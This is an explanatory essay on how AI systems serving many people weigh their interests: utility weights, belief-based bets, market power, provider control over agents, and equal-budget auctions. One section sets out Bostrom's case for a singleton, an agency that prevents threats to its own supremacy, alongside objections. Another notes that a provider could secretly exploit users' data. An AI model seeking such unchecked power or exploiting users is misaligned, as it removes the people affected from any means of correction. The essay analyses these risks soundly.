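Suppose a central AI has to choose between two work rotas for Ana and Ben. It uses a number, called a *utility*, to represent how good each rota is for each person. Rota X gives Ana 6 and Ben 2, while rota Y gives Ana 3 and Ben 6. If each person's utility has a weight of 0.5, Y wins by 4.5 to 4. If Ana's has a weight of 0.6 and Ben's 0.4, X wins by 4.4 to 4.2. The AI uses the same utilities and calculates correctly in both cases. As long as the weights add up to 1, X wins whenever Ana's is above about 0.57, so anyone who can set the weights can choose the rota.

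In general, such an AI picks the option with the highest value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and wᵢ is their weight. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum of this kind in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain what it assumes. Each person, and the AI too, must rank uncertain prospects by *expected utility*, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This requires that they can compare any two prospects and rank them consistently. Mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both must not change their order, and even a very good or bad outcome must stop mattering if it is unlikely enough. The AI must also respect *ex-ante Pareto*: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, and better for somebody, then it is better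 overall. ("Ex ante" means judged before anyone knows how things will turn out.)

A coin toss shows why these assumptions lead to a sum. Ana and Ben each want Friday off, and neither cares whether the other gets it. In one lottery, the coin gives the day off to both or to neither. In another, it gives the day off to exactly one of them. Each has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so by ex-ante Pareto the lotteries are equally good. If V is the AI's own utility, and V is 0 when nobody gets the day off, then

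½V(both) = ½V(only Ana) + ½V(only Ben),

and so V(both) = V(only Ana) + V(only Ben). The value of serving both people is the value of serving each of them, added up.

Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first lottery, because Ana and Ben always end up equally well off. They would then have to reject one of the assumptions. Some philosophers do this by applying the Pareto principle only to final outcomes. The economist Peter Diamond made a related objection in 1967. Suppose only one person can have Friday off and both would enjoy it equally. If their benefits are added with equal weights, tossing a coin scores no higher than giving the day to Ana. A central AI could break every such tie in Ana's favour and still satisfy the formula, even though Ben would never get a Friday off.

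The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It doesn't even give "equal weights" a fixed meaning, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If the AI doubled the numbers on Ana's utility scale, X would beat Y by 14 to 12 with equal weights. One solution is to set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But that treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for everybody, even if one person stands to lose her job and another a parking space.

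Efficiency does not protect anyone either. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an AI can be efficient even if it serves one person and disregards the other, since any change that helps the neglected person may leave the favoured one worse off.

Instructions to today's language models can work like a table that assigns weights to users' interests, though the models contain no such table. In the experiment with a shared computing budget, the coordinator's instructions were to do its best for everyone, while the team lead's were to put tokens where they did the most good. Rosa, whose job could wait, would probably get more under the first instruction than the second. Whoever writes the instruction has the same kind of power as someone who sets the weights, and with instructions users have a harder time seeing what they have lost.

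### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everybody to use the same probabilities. This is reasonable for a roulette wheel, but people who bet on a horse race usually disagree about the odds. As Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), the theorem doesn't carry over to such cases.

Critch worked out what an efficient AI does instead, using the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would agree to a rule that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each expects 27 from it, compared with 20 from an even split. An AI with fixed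 weights can't follow this rule, because it always splits the cake if the weights are roughly equal and always gives all of it to the same person if they are very unequal.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, state the general result. An efficient AI judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs, and it multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the AI then observed. Suppose Ana and Ben start with weights of 0.5 each. Ana puts the chance of rain at 80% and Ben puts it at 20%. If it rains, the products are

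Ana: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
Ben: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

The new weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. If the AI now had a cake to divide, giving it all to Ana would score 0.8 × 30 = 24 and splitting it would score 20, so Ana would get all of it. A dry day would have reversed the weights. If it rains five days in a row and neither changes their forecast, Ana's weight rises to 0.999, and the AI almost completely ignores what Ben wants.

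*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares this to a $100 bet on the year of Michael Jackson's birth. The year doesn't affect either side's plans, but it determines who gets the money. Ben accepted the shifting weights because he expected dry weather. Without those weights, both sides would have missed a bet they wanted to make.

The bet looks less attractive from the outside because, whatever the weather, one person ends up with a cake worth 30 and the other with nothing, while two halves would have been worth 40 in total. Ana and Ben both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a conflict between judging a plan by what people expect beforehand and judging it by how it turns out. The two standards are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not when people's probabilities differ, and economists disagree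 about which standard should take priority. For an AI that serves the same people for years, it seems hard to accept that a poor forecaster should lose nearly all influence over matters unrelated to the weather. Giving everyone a minimum weight would prevent that, but it would also rule out some bets that both sides want.

The result assumes that Ana and Ben know each other's forecasts and still disagree. If Ben has seen a weather report that Ana hasn't, she would do better to learn from him than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information, so people could trade private information for influence over a central AI. Critch also notes that people may misstate their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they could do without the AI in order to demand a higher weight. Someone who really has a good alternative can make that demand honestly,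 so people who can more easily leave have an advantage even when the formula treats everyone alike.

### Money, skill and data among many agents

A market also gives some people more weight than others, although nobody writes the weights down. Suppose Ben and Cleo would enjoy Ana's bicycle equally, but Cleo is richer, so she loses only half as much enjoyment as Ben when she gives up the same amount of money. If Ben would pay up to 60, she would pay up to 120. Cleo gets the bicycle because she bids more, which has the same effect as giving her enjoyment twice the weight of Ben's.

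Better agents add to this advantage. In Project Deal, a stronger model was worth a few dollars per item. *Virtual Agent Economies* anticipates "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents strike deals far more often than people could, much as trading programs do on stock exchanges. An extra $2 per deal hardly matters over ten deals, but over a thousand it adds up to $2,000, which could pay for an even better agent. The law may do little about this at present. *Regulating AI Agents* finds the European Union's AI Act lacking on both the fair distribution of agents' benefits and the fairness of their decisions.

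An agent is also weaker if it can't get its user's data. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) observes that watches and health services already record people's sleep, activity and stress, but that the companies behind them often restrict access. The user's chosen assistant may therefore lack the data that would help it most, while the company that holds the data can build its own assistant with full access.

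The company that runs a marketplace has power over people who never buy anything from it directly. In the *Magentic Marketplace* simulation, agents usually accepted the first proposal they received. A platform that decided whose proposal arrived first could therefore steer sales without changing any prices.

### One provider behind a million agents

Suppose a million people each have a personal agent and one provider runs all of them. Their information may all be in one database, and the provider can change the code that keeps the users apart. It could then find out with a single search that the bicycle is worth 40 to Ana and 60 to Ben. For this sale, the provider would know as much as an all-knowing AI, but it might not use the knowledge for Ana and Ben. It could buy the bicycle at 40, sell it at 60 and keep the entire gain. The profit-seeking broker in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model,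 who had to ask for the values, could keep only a quarter of the possible gains.

A provider has power even if it never looks at the data. It can replace the model behind every agent overnight, favour businesses that pay it, close someone's account, or choose what the agents aim for. Talebirad and colleagues give the example of a student who has been drifting away from her goals for weeks. An agent that knows her well could point this out, but a platform that earns money from advertising could use the same knowledge to sell her distractions.

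Contracts, privacy law and the fear of losing customers all restrain providers, and the experiments in earlier sections produced no evidence of a provider abusing its position. Still, the number of independent organisations that could read the data or change how the agents behave is a more useful measure of how widely power is spread than the number of agents. In this example there is only one such organisation.

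Running the agent on the user's device would stop the provider from reading the data. Talebirad and colleagues argue that this gives the user control over the agent's memory and what it may observe. Local agents are also becoming more practical, since the best small models are much more capable for their size than earlier ones. But there is little evidence that they work well. Talebirad and colleagues give only a preliminary account of one person's six months of using their prototype, Organizm. Most of the strongest models are available only on company servers, so a user who insists on a local agent may get a weaker negotiator. The developer of a local model has also shaped its behaviour, but can't change a copy that the user declines to update.

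*Portability*, the ability to take one's data to another provider, makes leaving easier because the new agent doesn't have to start from nothing. But if Ana left Instinct, whose network connects only its own users, her agent could no longer make plans with her friends' agents. For that she would also need *interoperability*, which lets agents from different providers deal with one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rules requiring both as a way to keep markets open to smaller companies, even where AI favours large ones.

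If switching is easy, a provider has to treat users well to keep them. But users can only leave over problems they notice, and the people in Project Deal rated a weaker agent's results as highly as a stronger one's. Competition between providers may therefore protect users from high fees and frequent breakdowns better than from an agent that gets them worse prices without their noticing.

Ramesh Raskar, who leads a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on open networks of agents, doubts that users will have much choice. Walsh reports in *Who will own the AI agent economy?* that Raskar thinks nine out of ten possible paths lead to corporate control. He compares the danger to mobile phones, where people with new design ideas are locked into existing systems. His project works on shared services that let agents find and identify one another, similar to the web's common address system.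 Such services would make switching easier, but they would also give power to whoever runs them. If most agents deal only with those on a trusted register, whoever keeps the register can exclude people from the market.

### The case for one decision-maker

Some writers have also argued about how much power one decision-maker should have over the world as a whole. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A central AI that runs a clinic is not a singleton, because courts and governments have authority over it. A superintelligent machine could be one, as could a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

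Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. Two states in an arms race might both prefer to stop, but neither can safely stop alone. A singleton could make both stop. It could also prevent a destructive race to colonise space, or stop one group from using a technological lead to harm everybody else. These tasks would require much less knowledge than planning an economy. A singleton could end an arms race by finding the weapons, without learning what millions of people would pay for goods such as bicycles.

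Bostrom himself raises the danger that a bad singleton would ruin an entire civilisation. When one state among many adopts a disastrous economic system, people can leave, rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries provide an example for reformers. None of this would help under a bad singleton, and good enough surveillance could make it permanent. Bostrom replies that a singleton could contain many independent groups with their own goals, enforce only a few basic conditions such as security, and let its inhabitants or their representatives decide what it does. This answers the complaint that a singleton must be rigid or bureaucratic, but it is less convincing on the danger of a bad one, because only a well-meaning singleton would choose to preserve that diversity. The case for a singleton therefore depends on whether a permanent mistake is less likely, or less harmful, than a catastrophe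 caused by rivalry.

A singleton can form without a central AI. Bostrom considers a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. If enough agents adopted it, the rest would have good reason to join, and the code could end up governing everyone. Personal agents that shared a code and all refused to deal with outsiders might produce the same result, even if no one had planned it.

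Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are more worried about centralisation that happens for ordinary commercial reasons. Their model of ownership suggests that AI will favour larger organisations, and they describe how economic power can then become political power. Large companies can afford more lobbying, and research on the United States has found that government policy follows the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Companies whose AI systems search, summarise and select information also influence what citizens know. In the longer run, if AI makes education less rewarding, people may invest less in it, which could weaken their ability to take part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this last effect an open question.

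A defender of large organisations could reply that democracies have long lived with big companies, and that five firms are easier to supervise than five million. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly agree, since they think the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether those with power are accountable. But a company that influences both the law and the news can weaken the institutions meant to hold it to account. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list counterweights, including citizens' assemblies and rights over personal data, without endorsing any of them.

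### The case for many

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that highly capable AI could consist of many services, each built for a limited task, so no single system would need broad goals or lasting power. The popularity of personal agents counts against this as a prediction, because people evidently want one system that can read their messages, plan a trip and pay for it. It counts less against this as advice, because a personal agent can still call on separate services for the hardest work, and its authority can remain limited to one person's affairs.

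Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has argued that personal agents could settle many conflicts by bargaining, because they would make negotiation much easier. If Ben wants to hold a late party, his agent could offer each neighbour's agent a payment. A general ban on noise after eleven would stop the party however much it matters to Ben and however little it may bother his neighbours. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes a similar exchange, in which two agents want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user.

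The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit applies however easy negotiation becomes, so some worthwhile agreements will still fail. A neighbour may also demand far more than would compensate her for the noise because she knows that Ben needs everyone's consent. But a fixed ban also prevents many worthwhile parties, and bargaining only has to do better than the ban. Unequal wealth is the more serious problem. If Cleo can easily pay for either quiet or noise, she will get her way in most disputes, and the people she pays may accept mainly because they need the money.

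Pluralists also value having many agents because it makes refusal possible. *Virtual Agent Economies* cites a traffic result in which a planner that directly controlled most of the vehicles could not both make participation worthwhile for everyone and withstand competition, and competition was essential for the best overall result. The planner did better on Pigou's two roads, so neither example shows which arrangement is better for traffic in general.

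Many agents can also together cause harm that none of them intends. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and covers conditions that can make them worse, including network effects, selection pressures and destabilising dynamics. *Virtual Agent Economies* points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among personal agents could happen before any user could object.

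One central AI could make the same mistake everywhere at once, so these dangers don't show that it would be safer. Many of the risks have remedies that leave the agents separate, such as the private random numbers that spread jobs across two servers, but someone has to apply these remedies. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests keeping the agents' economy partly separate from the human one, so that a crash in one doesn't spread to the other. It also concedes that no single actor controls how separate the two are, and that people would first have to solve a coordination problem to achieve this separation. Those who reject a central decision-maker therefore still need institutions that can make rules for everybody's agents.

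### Equal budgets for every agent

*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes a way to stop rich users from outbidding everyone else. The proposal builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which people with equal purchasing power divide resources by auction. Each user would get the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue. The result should pass Dworkin's *envy test*, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

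Suppose Ana and Ben each get 150 credits to spend on a shared computer that is free for 10 hours tonight and 10 hours at the weekend. Ana has a deadline, so an hour tonight is worth 4 to her and an hour at the weekend is worth 1. For Ben, the values are 2 and 1. Supply and demand balance when an hour costs 20 credits tonight and 10 at the weekend. Ana buys 7.5 hours tonight. Ben buys all 10 weekend hours and the remaining 2.5 hours tonight.

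| | Value of Ana's hours | Value of Ben's hours |
|---|---|---|
| To Ana | 30 | 20 |
| To Ben | 15 | 15 |

Neither Ana nor Ben would gain by swapping. They had equal budgets and faced the same prices, so each could have bought what the other bought and chose not to. The auction also avoids the hardest problem with a weighted sum, which is deciding how Ana's utility compares with Ben's. If their values were added with equal weights, the auction would score 45, while giving Ana all of tonight's hours and Ben the weekend would score 50. The paper calls such a difference the *price of fairness*.

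Equal budgets would leave several inequalities in place. *Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of what it buys. If Ben's agent needs two hours for work that Ana's finishes in one, the same credits buy him half as much work. The auction would also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one, and some places have less computing power than others.

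The paper considers letting people exchange the special currency for ordinary money, under regulation, which could give money influence again. If Ben sold his credits to Cleo to pay his rent, their budgets would no longer be equal. A ban on selling would keep the budgets equal, but it would also prevent Ben from using his share for what he needs most.

People also have different needs. Someone with a chronic illness may have to spend most of her credits on arrangements that others don't need, and Dworkin proposed a form of insurance for such cases. The envy test can also fail when there is only one of something that everybody badly wants, such as the last appointment with a specialist. The losing bidders keep their credits, but that doesn't help them if the credits can't buy anything nearly as good.

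The auction also needs an authority to run it. This authority has to check that nobody collects ten budgets by registering ten agents, and decide which resources are auctioned and how often people get new credits. A provider that made these decisions alone could favour some users over others even if every budget were the same size.
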